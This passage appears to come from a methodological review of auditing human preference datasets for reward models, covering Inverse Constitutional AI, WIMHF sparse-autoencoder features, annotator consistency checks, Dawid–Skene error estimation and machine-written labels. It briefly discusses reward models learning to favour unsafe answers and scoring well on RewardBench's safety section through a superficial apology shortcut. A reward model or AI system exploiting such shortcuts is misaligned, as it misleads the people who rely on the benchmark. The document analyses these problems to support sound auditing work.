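| uses a numbered list | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| is overly general and vague | 26.8% (9.6%) | 26.1% (23.1%) |
| puts neutrality before information | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

An accuracy below 50% means annotators tended to choose the other response. PRISM participants therefore leaned towards neutral answers, and Arena voters leaned against them.

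In the first row, the model labeled one response "overly lengthy" in 97% of the comparisons, which is implausible for ordinary chatbot answers. It probably just picked the longer one. If so, the result repeats the familiar preference for length, and nobody checked whether the longer responses were actually too long.

Accuracy and relevance can be combined into one number, as Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, do with a measure they call strength. When the order of the responses is random, it simplifies to

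strength = (2 × accuracy − 1) × relevance

A principle's strength is the share of all comparisons in which it matches the label minus the share in which it contradicts the label. Favouring numbered lists has a strength of 0.08 in PRISM and 0.11 in Chatbot Arena. The figure is higher for Arena because its voters more often had to choose between a response with a numbered list and one without, although PRISM participants favoured the lists more consistently when they had that choice.

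The follow-up study applied a fixed list of traits to MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo labelled every comparison. The strength of the preference for longer answers was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert labels, 0.37 in both non-expert sets and 0.38 for the model. The researchers suggest that non-experts and the model may follow simpler rules. But experts who chose more randomly would also produce lower values, so the comparison doesn't prove that the experts were less biased.

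A constitution can also mislead when the comparisons were selected by their outcome. Findeis and colleagues wanted to know why PRISM participants from one region ranked the model Mistral 7B unusually high. They derived principles from 30 comparisons in which these participants had chosen Mistral, and the principles favoured concise answers. But because Mistral won every comparison in the sample, any trait that distinguished its answers would have predicted the labels. If its answers were shorter than its rivals', "prefer the concise answer" would score well even if the participants didn't care about length. An auditor should also include the comparisons that Mistral lost.

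### Differences first, labels last

In WIMHF, Movva and colleagues start with the embeddings of the two responses, each a list of 1,536 numbers. They subtract one list from the other to describe how the responses differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers in the result. A sparse autoencoder then converts this description into a few recurring patterns.

It is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder turns the 1,536 differences into 32 values, called features, and sets all but a few of them to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original differences from what is left:

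embedding of A − embedding of B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a pattern of 1,536 numbers that is the same for every pair, and each z is the amount of that pattern in a given pair. Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt differences are as close as possible to the real ones. "Sparse" means that most z values are zero, with only about four of the 32 features active in a pair on average. Because so few are active at a time, the network does best by learning patterns that recur in many pairs, and a person can often name these patterns.

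Each feature can be positive or negative, depending on which response shows the pattern. If response A is a bulleted list and response B is a refusal, a feature for lists would be positive, a feature for refusals negative, and most of the others zero. Many sparse autoencoders allow only positive values, but when Movva and colleagues tried that, the network learned each pattern twice, once for each response, which wasted features.

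The whole procedure goes as follows.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the embedding differences of one dataset.
2. For each feature, show GPT-5 five pairs in which its value is especially large, and ask for a short description of what distinguishes the responses. Repeat this with other pairs to get five candidate descriptions.
3. Check the descriptions. GPT-5 mini reads 300 pairs it hasn't seen and marks which response fits the description better, with +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. The correlation between these marks and the feature's real values is the description's fidelity. Keep the best description, and drop the feature if the correlation isn't significant after a Bonferroni correction.
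4. Estimate whether each remaining feature predicts the label when the difference in length stays the same:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γ × length difference)

The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is the average difference between the predicted win rates when the feature is positive and when it is negative. In otherwise even comparisons, a change of −30 points would mean that a response with the feature wins about 35% of the time.

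In the third step, an average of 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features had a description that passed the check, across seven datasets. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, the standard statistical way to summarise many numbers with a few, an average of only 4.9 passed.

The first three steps don't use the labels. They show which preferences a dataset can measure, and these differed sharply between two datasets whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the features mostly concern style and whether a model engages with a contentious question. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote deliberately varied answers, the features concern content, such as luxury or budget recommendations.

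Raising the number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct features the autoencoder found in Community Alignment from 24 to 72. The extra features didn't improve predictions of the labels overall, but an auditor looking for a rare bias may still want the longer list.

### How well the features explain the choices

The features' AUC averages 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, but it varies widely between datasets. In the table, "Reddit" refers to pairs of comments in which the chosen one received at least twice as many upvotes as the other.

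| Dataset | Reward model | Full embeddings | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.700 |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.671 |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.711 | 0.687 |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.647 | 0.587 |

WIMHF's features capture nearly everything the reward model learned on LMArena, but only 30% of the reward model's advantage over guessing on HH-RLHF. About half of that advantage on HH-RLHF was already missing from the embeddings. WIMHF's list of biases is therefore much less complete for HH-RLHF than for LMArena.

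Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and WIMHF never used these explanations. Movva and colleagues had a language model compare 5,000 of them with the features active in the same response pair. In 60.4% of cases, at least one active feature matched something the annotator mentioned. When the comparison used four random inactive features instead, the rate was 33.3%.

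The 27-point gap is good evidence that the features describe differences people notice. It is weaker evidence of what they prefer, because the judge had instructions to ignore direction. For example, an annotator who praised a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI". The random rate of one third also suggests that many descriptions are broad enough to fit almost anything.

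### Opposite preferences in different datasets

On LMArena, refusing the user's request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. A language model labeled more features in 10,000 comparisons from each dataset so that their effects could be compared across datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. LMArena voters liked an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison.

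Developers often combine such datasets for training. Contradictory labels may then cancel out, or the outcome may depend on each dataset's share of the mix. Movva and colleagues recommend resolving these conflicts before training.

HH-RLHF and LMArena may conflict over refusals partly because their annotators answered different questions. HH-RLHF's red-teaming workers had to pick the more harmful response, while LMArena's visitors voted for the answer they liked better. The same person could mark a response as harmful in one task and vote for it in the other without changing their mind. Before treating two datasets as evidence of different values, an auditor should check whether their annotators answered the same question.

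### When the labels are right and the lesson is wrong

The most surprising feature in Community Alignment was an emphasis on sustainability, which lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Judging from the comparisons, annotators seem to have preferred answers that kept to the question. When someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, one response recommended renting or thrift shopping for the sake of the planet. When someone else wanted help building a first website, a response told them to consider the environmental impact of an online presence. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or to the left of it.

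These labels are correct by almost any reference judgement, so relabelling would not help. The problem comes from the responses, because a model that had to write varied answers brought up sustainability where nobody had asked about it. A reward model trained on these comparisons could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even when a user asks how to cut emissions. The remedy is to add comparisons in which sustainability is relevant.

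WIMHF uses the embeddings of the responses without the prompt, so irrelevant advice about solar panels may activate the same feature as a good answer to a question about solar panels. A person had to read the examples to notice the difference, and Movva and colleagues recommend treating every feature description as a starting point for such reading.

### Which preferences vary between annotators?

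Since Community Alignment identifies its annotators, Movva and colleagues could give each of them a separate coefficient for each feature:

β for annotator a ~ Normal(β, τ²)

This is a random-slopes model, in which the mean β is the typical preference and the standard deviation τ measures how much annotators differ. The researchers ran a regression for each annotator and then pooled the results. Estimates from a few hundred choices would vary even if every annotator had the same preference, so τ includes only the variation beyond what sampling error would produce.

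The model can also be used to estimate the share of annotators who lean against the majority. For prose instead of lists, zero is 0.37/0.42 = 0.88 standard deviations above the mean, and about 19% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. This matches the reported 18%, apart from rounding.

| Feature | β | τ | Implied share leaning the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
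| Sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Concrete, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

The last row shows why the share alone is a poor measure of disagreement. Many annotators fall on both sides of zero, but hardly any of them care much about outdoor activities. The shares also depend on the assumption that preferences follow a bell curve. If annotators formed two distinct groups, the true share could be quite different.

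Adapting layout to each user's preference is relatively harmless. When the researchers estimated a single layout coefficient for each annotator from 16 conversations, the AUC on that annotator's other choices rose by about 1.1 points.

### Flipping 1,000 votes

WIMHF assigns every comparison a value for each feature, so an auditor who finds a troubling preference can locate the labels that produced it. Movva and colleagues did this for the refusal feature on LMArena. In the comparisons where the feature was strongest, voters nearly always chose the response that fulfilled a toxic request over the one that refused it.

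The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of these comparisons, trained a reward model on the altered data and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. A model trained on the original votes got 8.9% of the safety questions right, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had evidently learned to favour unsafe answers. With 1,000 comparisons swapped, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the other subjects did not change significantly.

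It is less clear what the reward model learned from the flips. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for superficial patterns and found that apologetic refusals mark the correct answers in its safety section. Every response with this pattern was correct, and the odds of being correct were 161 times as high as for responses without it. A reward model that had learned to score apologies highly would therefore do well on this section without being able to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one. Ruling this out would require testing the reward model on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

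Movva and colleagues describe the original votes as misaligned and flipping them as data curation. Whether flipping votes corrects a bias depends on the judgement used as the reference. HH-RLHF's workers were told to value honesty, but LMArena's visitors were not told to reward safety. If a visitor asks for an explicit story and votes against a refusal, the label is correct by the standard of the question they answered, because it accurately reports their preference.

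There are still good reasons to override the vote. A developer trains one model for millions of people, and those whom a harmful answer might hurt had no vote. These reasons can justify a policy without making the vote a mistake. The distinction matters most in borderline cases. One of the researchers' examples of an unsafe choice is an interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. This is ordinary material for horror fiction, and another developer might reasonably want a chatbot to write it.

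Flipping a label also goes further than dropping the comparison, because it records that someone preferred the refusal when they chose the opposite. An auditor who flips labels should at least keep the originals and document the rule. Otherwise, later users of the dataset will mistake the developer's policy for public opinion.

The problem is greater for rankings. When the researchers recalculated LMArena's scores with the flipped votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of direct comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. The new ranking may be more useful to a company that wants a cautious model, but it no longer measures what the voters preferred.

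### What the two methods miss

Both methods find correlations, which can be confounded just as in an ordinary regression. Findeis and colleagues add that several quite different constitutions may reproduce the same labels equally well, so a principle that helps predict the labels may not be one that any annotator used. Such a principle can still matter, because a reward model may learn a correlation whatever its cause.

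A model doesn't learn every correlation, though. UNMASK tests whether a trained classifier relies on a pattern by having a language model edit the pattern out of a text while keeping its meaning, then measuring whether the classifier's prediction changes. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns predicted the labels. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of one label by ten, but neither classifier used it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar filter to reward models. From 50 pairs of responses, it identified six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious language. These experiments test only what models use, so to learn what influenced the annotators, an auditor would have to show people both versions of a text.

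The descriptions are also much less precise than they look. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass WIMHF's check, but a description with that fidelity explains only 3% of the variation in its feature. The average fidelity was 0.33, which corresponds to 11%. Part of the shortfall is because a mark with only three possible values can't closely track a continuous one, but a description such as "refuses user's request" is still only a rough label for a group of comparisons.

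WIMHF is particularly weak at detecting preferences about correctness. Text embeddings mostly represent what a response is about and how it is written, and a wrong date changes neither very much. Movva and colleagues therefore removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. As a result, their findings can't show whether annotators prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, which is one of the most important questions for an auditor. The activations inside a language model may contain more information about correctness. *SparseRM* (2025) trains its reward model on features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from these activations. On a test of truthfulness, four of the ten most important features concerned whether a statement was correct.

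Inverse Constitutional AI can test for correctness directly, but the result is only as reliable as the language model's knowledge. Its principles can also make a bias look like a preference for quality. Suppose annotators favour long answers and the language model tends to rate long answers as clearer. The principle "choose the clearer response" will then reproduce the labels well, and the auditor will mistake a length bias for good judgement. WIMHF has a similar weakness because one OpenAI model writes the descriptions and another checks them. Ravuru and Srivastava used models from different companies for these two tasks, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove tendencies that all such models share.

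Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, using each method's ten leading features per dataset. With length controlled, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features significantly predicted the labels, against 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. When all the features for a dataset were included in one regression, the numbers were 34 and 21. Inverse Constitutional AI did not identify the preference for unsafe answers in LMArena or the aversion to sustainability in Community Alignment. Its principles tended to be general, such as answering "with creativity and clarity".

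WIMHF's developers ran this comparison, and its rules may have favored their method. A language model had to label the texts for each Inverse Constitutional AI principle, while WIMHF could use the autoencoder's exact values, which contain more information than the written descriptions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, Inverse Constitutional AI had more significant features than WIMHF in the joint regression, eight to four.

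Inverse Constitutional AI is more practical for an auditor with only a few dozen comparisons, because a language model can propose principles from a single example, whereas an autoencoder needs enough data for patterns to recur. In a large dataset, WIMHF is better at finding narrow preferences. One of its features in PRISM concerns answers about the Israel–Palestine conflict and is active in only 2% of comparisons, so Inverse Constitutional AI would discard it at the default threshold of 10%. Using both is sensible if the budget allows, since each found preferences that the other missed. A dataset may still be biased even if neither method finds a suspicious feature, because neither can detect a preference about a property that never differs between paired responses.

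## Do the labels express stable judgements, and whose?

A feature can predict the labels without reflecting a stable preference that annotators share. Some annotators may have no preference and pick a response only because the form requires one. Others might choose differently a week later, or use "helpful" to mean what another annotator would call "friendly". Auditors can look for these problems by having several people label the same comparisons and by asking the same person twice.

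### What agreement measures

Two people who flip coins agree on half of all comparisons, so a raw agreement rate needs a correction for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a standard way to make it:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two annotators label ten comparisons. Both pick the first response in five, both pick the second in three, and they disagree on two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random without replacement from all 20 will differ. Since 12 labels are "first" and 8 are "second", that chance is 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19) = 0.505. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2/0.505 = 0.60. It equals 1 when annotators always agree and is close to 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

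A high alpha shows that annotators respond to the same thing, which may not be quality. If everyone always picks the longer response, alpha is 1. A weaker shared bias also produces agreement. If annotators ignore quality and independently pick the longer response 80% of the time, two of them agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of comparisons. If the longer response comes first half the time, the disagreement expected by chance is 0.5, and alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36.

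An auditor can expose this by recoding the same labels as "longer" and "shorter" instead of "first" and "second". The expected disagreement then becomes 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, the same as the observed disagreement, and alpha falls to 0. Once you know that these people like long answers, their agreement contains no further information. With real data, such a drop is as ambiguous as a raw win rate, because the longer responses may have been better.

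### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often each annotator is wrong when nobody knows the right answers.

1. Guess the correct label of each record, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's error rates by comparing their labels with these guesses, separately for each correct label.
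3. Recalculate how probable each label is, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

It may seem odd that this can work at all. The information comes from the pattern of agreement. Take three annotators whose errors are equally common in both directions, and define an annotator's lead as 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If their errors are independent, then for any two of them

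2 × agreement rate − 1 = lead of one × lead of the other

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of comparisons, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Ana's squared lead is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so her lead is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. The same arithmetic gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cleo. When Ben and Cleo both disagree with Ana, a majority vote would adopt their answer, even though it has only a 51% chance of being right.

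The estimates depend on the assumption that, given the correct answer, annotators make mistakes independently of one another. A shared bias violates this assumption. The annotators who pick the longer response 80% of the time agree with one another on 68% of comparisons, so each has an estimated lead of 0.6 and an estimated accuracy of 80%. If length is unrelated to quality, their real accuracy is 50%. The method has in effect treated the longer response as the correct answer. A careful colleague who always picks the better response would agree with them half the time, so the method would estimate that colleague's accuracy at 50% and give their labels no weight.

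Reference judgements on even some of the records would reveal the problem. Without them, the Dawid–Skene model is best at finding people who guess or misread the instructions, because other annotators don't share their errors. It also assumes that each comparison has one correct answer, so it treats an annotator with unusual taste as one with a high error rate.

### Asking the same person twice

A person who answers the same question differently on two occasions was careless, undecided, or influenced by something that changed in between. Ghafouri and colleagues take this idea from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. He concluded that these people had answered without having a real opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

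The paper proposes four checks:

- *Temporal consistency*: does a person rate the same item similarly at different times?
- *Framing consistency*: does the rating survive a change of wording that leaves the meaning alone?
- *Order consistency*: does the choice stay the same when the two responses swap places?
- *Cross-item consistency*: does the person take similar positions on different items that concern the same value?

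Existing datasets contain few deliberate repeats, so the researchers searched for accidental ones. They used embeddings to find similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
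| Rate for the median annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In the most striking case, a PRISM participant wrote "Hello", received "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A stable opinion of the reply is unlikely to explain all three scores.

The percentages are less convincing than the example. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs contain identical responses. The other 71 differ at least slightly, and a different answer may deserve a different score. In the paper's robustness check, which applies the same thresholds to a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% are inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count. Many pairs in the wider pool may be different models' answers to the same prompt, since PRISM participants rated up to four such answers at a time.

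The researchers kept only the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical. They did not report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so we cannot calculate how often people contradicted themselves. They judged 25 of the 44 to be non-attitudes, because they could think of no plausible preference about the content, and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, but this result is partly circular because generic content was one of the grounds for that classification.

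Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. In later turns of a PRISM conversation, both answers came from the same model and could be identical. One case is a thank-you reply about investment tips, which a model is unlikely to have written word for word in two separate conversations. A person who scored two identical answers 100 and 50 on one screen may just have felt obliged to pick a winner.

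Ratings can also change without any change in preference. If someone rates every answer 30 points lower on a bad day, the ranking stays the same, and a reward model trained on comparisons within each turn would learn the same preferences. For preference data, the better test of stability is whether people pick the same response again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people repeat their own judgements. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past questions, and one response in each pair drew on stored personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where they had first found one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had found it "slightly better". With so few pairs, this difference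 could easily be chance (z = 1.4), but it is in the expected direction and suggests that Anthropic's decision to drop the weakest preferences from its data was reasonable.

Even a 68% repeat rate has a serious consequence. If a person picks response A with probability p each time, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 68% when p is 80%. No model could then predict more than about 80% of these people's choices, however good it was. (Some may have switched to "about the same" instead of the other response, which would make them more consistent than this suggests.)

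People can be more consistent when they only describe responses. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later saw 24 of the pairs again in reverse order. They repeated their rating for similarity of meaning on 19 pairs and for overall similarity on 16, and the average change was a third of a point or less.

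### When the wording changes

Each person in PluriHarms rated all 150 prompts once, so the dataset can show how sensitive ratings are to wording, but not whether people would rate the same prompt the same way again. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs equivalent in meaning, and in the other four they expected one prompt to be rated as more harmful. In one of those four, one prompt is about how to gain the trust of children under 12 and the other is about how to gain the trust of teenagers.

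Li and colleagues generated PluriHarms by writing variants of the same prompt at different levels of harm, so differences between similar prompts are often intended. The headline figure of 35.7% nevertheless counts every difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent, whatever its direction. According to the paper's appendix, annotators in 106 of the observations rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, which the researchers classed as consistent. Without those 106, at most 134 of the 673 observations, or 19.9%, are inconsistent.

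The 15-point threshold is also questionable. The researchers chose it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's ratings. If those differences follow a bell curve around zero, about 32% of them will exceed one standard deviation however careful the annotators are.

The three pairs of equivalent requests are the best evidence on whether the labels are stable. Ratings within a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 observations. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

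| Equivalent pair | Average harm ratings | Differences above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Executives at Goldman Sachs | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Sabotaging a reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Individuals changed their ratings about equally often for the app and the reactor. For the app, the changes nearly cancelled out, so they behave like noise that more annotators would average out. For the reactor, the wording moved the average by 15 points, and adding annotators would not remove that gap. An auditor who reports only a single inconsistency rate hides this difference.

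### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed?

The paper's most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis uses another measure of inconsistency, which involves no repeated or reworded prompts. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and the researchers calculated for each person and theme

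inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many of their ratings drawn at random

A low ratio is supposed to indicate a coherent position, but it may also occur when a rater reacts to the topic instead of judging each request. The prompts within a theme can range from innocent to dangerous. Someone who rates a physics question about reactors 5 and sabotage instructions 95 has a high variance within the theme because they distinguish between the requests. Someone who rates every prompt about reactors 90 has a low variance.

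This could explain the paper's next finding that people with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios. The correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable annotators are more permissive, but the pattern could also arise because people who consider whole topics harmful give high ratings with little variation. Either way, the abstract's statement that filtering shifts average ratings by over 13 points is too strong. Thirteen points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half moves the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

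The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

The paper gives no denominator for the 18.6%. Out of all 150 prompts, 17 changes would be 11.3%. Adding the 11 changes from the other half gives 28, or 18.7%, so the reported figure probably combines both halves, although only the first represents filtering. It could also be 17 changes among about 91 prompts, if the analysis left out the rest. If the first explanation is right, as seems likelier, keeping the "good" annotators changed 11% of the verdicts and keeping the "bad" ones changed 7%. A randomly chosen half would have been a useful comparison, because dropping any 50 people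 will change some close votes. PluriHarms has many close votes by design, because 64% of its prompts were written to fall in the middle of the harm scale.

Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate the objection that richer noise models could account for all of this, for example by giving each annotator a separate noise level. They reply that a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on the wording. The reactor ratings support this reply, since a noise level for each annotator does not correct a shift in the average. A noise model seems adequate for the greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces a better reward model.

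Their practical advice is more reliable than their percentages. They recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, at least 20 items apart and preferably in another session. For a job of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, 5% repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to judge one annotator, which seems optimistic. If an annotator makes the same choice in 14 of 20 repeats, the margin of error is 20 percentage points, so the auditor can barely distinguish them from someone guessing. Pooling the repeats from 100 annotators gives a precise figure for the dataset as a whole.

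### Do different groups read the question differently?

Annotators can pass every consistency check and still interpret the question differently from one another. If one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, each will choose the same response next week as this week. Psychologists who design tests want measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it a necessary condition for comparing groups.

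Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of this condition for a single question. It occurs when people from two groups answer the question differently despite being alike in what it should measure. Comparing people who are alike is essential because an overall difference between the groups might reflect a real difference in what they want.

In an invented example, an auditor shows annotators two responses to a worried patient, one informative and one comforting. The auditor asks which response they would rather receive and, separately, which is more helpful. Among those who would rather receive the informative response, 85% of nurses but only 55% of teachers also call it more helpful. These nurses and teachers want the same response, so the gap comes from how they use the word "helpful".

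Logistic regression can test this on all the comparisons together:

P(calls the informative response more helpful) = σ(a + b × would rather receive it + c × group)

If c differs clearly from zero, the question has DIF. In the example, c is log(0.85/0.15) − log(0.55/0.45) = 1.53. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions, perhaps by asking separately about accuracy and tone. If the groups instead differed equally on both questions, so that c was zero, new instructions would not make them agree, and the developer would have to decide whose wishes to follow.

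The weakness of this matching is that it assumes nurses and teachers interpret the question "Which would you rather receive?" in the same way, and the regression cannot test that assumption. Interviews in which annotators explain their choices are slower but can reveal interpretations that nobody thought to test.

### How much does an annotator's background matter?

Recent studies find that background affects labels, though usually less than the content does. Li and colleagues found that people who had more experience of online toxicity or used social media more rated prompts as more harmful. Annotators who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings when taken one by one, and 6.9% when the researchers allowed them to interact. Features of the prompts explained 27.3%. Ghafouri and colleagues found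 almost no relationship between the same traits and their inconsistency ratio, so an auditor can't use demographics to screen for unreliable annotators.

These results concern ratings of how harmful a prompt is. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) instead asked people to choose between two courses of action, and collected about 23,000 annotations from ten people per scenario. People of different nationalities, ages and genders chose the action that expressed a given trait at similar rates. This is reassuring about overall leanings, but groups with similar averages can still disagree about individual scenarios. If young people chose the assertive action only in one half of the scenarios and old people only in the other half, both groups would have a rate of 50%.

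Individual annotators can differ widely even when the differences between demographic groups are small. In Community Alignment, for example, the estimates for individual annotators showed large differences in how much they like lists. Balancing a sample by age and gender may do little to balance it on such tastes.

### Could working conditions change the labels?

A rater's mood and tiredness change during a shift, while their background stays roughly the same. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that people under prolonged stress come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and unconditionally and put off practical advice.

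The best public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, whose job is to review violent and abusive material. Some of the same companies supply annotators for preference data, but public sources don't show how many people do both jobs, or whether the strain affects their choices as annotators.

Under the proposed mechanism, a fraction f of the labels comes from people in a changed state that raises their probability of choosing a validating response by δ, so the overall probability rises by f × δ. If, for example, f is 20% and δ is 15 points, the overall probability rises by 3 points. An auditor would need about 2,200 independent discordant pairs to detect a shift of that size in the pooled labels, and still couldn't tell what caused it. An auditor who knew which labels came from strained annotators could compare them with the others, and would need only about 170 discordant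 pairs from each group.

The paper's most direct test of its hypothesis is the prediction that annotators' preference for validating responses grows with their exposure to distressing content. Only companies with records of who labelled what, and when, can check this. The other four predictions concern how trained models behave. The planned pilot study would give 200 prompts, from factual questions to expressions of grief, to three versions of one open model and measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings. According to the paper, the pilot tests the method of measuring responses, and a positive result would not show that annotators' stress was the cause.

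A company could run a more informative test by inserting the same few comparisons at random points in people's shifts. If people choose validating responses to these comparisons more often after a run of distressing prompts, the content of the comparisons can't be the reason. Stable choices would count against the hypothesis.

### Labels written by a machine

Some labels in a human feedback dataset may come from annotators who paste the comparison into a chatbot and copy its answer, and agreement statistics are unlikely to catch them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had language models repeat the annotation work of 14 studies. In the seven studies with higher reliability, the average alpha between people was 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with people at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, where the tasks were harder, people agreed with one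 another at 0.28 and the same models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44, so a chatbot's labels would match other annotators' labels slightly better than a person's would.

Models' errors still differ from people's. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) found that language models labelling a contested political topic drifted from strong positions towards neutral labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic judges chose the personalised answers far more often than the users did, despite having the same personal information. An annotator who copies a chatbot's verdicts would add such leanings to data recorded as human judgements.

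If several annotators consult the same chatbot, they make the same mistakes, and the Dawid–Skene model overestimates their accuracy because they agree. They may also do well on repeated items, because a chatbot often gives the same verdict twice. A more promising way to detect them is to have several chatbots label the data and look for annotators who agree with one of them unusually often. If people typically agree with a given chatbot on 65% of comparisons, someone who agrees with it on 90% of 200 comparisons is more than seven standard errors above the typical rate. Unusually fast answers to long comparisons would strengthen the suspicion.

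### Filter, model or preserve?

Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting labels. Some want to remove the unreliable ones, some want to model each annotator, and others want to keep every label and publish the disagreement.

The best argument for filtering is that some disagreement comes from mistakes that the annotators themselves would admit. *VariErr NLI* (2024) asked four annotators to judge whether one sentence follows from another and to explain each answer. The annotators later reviewed all the explanations, including their own. Some labels failed this review, and the researchers conclude that errors are often hidden among legitimate differences. An auditor can call a label wrong without an outside expert if the annotator has rejected their own reasoning for it.

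Some of the same data also supports modelling annotators individually. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that the four VariErr annotators agreed only moderately and had recognisable habits. One, for example, chose "neutral" more often than the others. If such habits are stable, a model can learn them and predict how each person would judge a new case, and a developer can decide how to combine the predictions. This requires annotator identifiers and many labels per person. The model can also learn habits that are only biases, such as always choosing the longer response.

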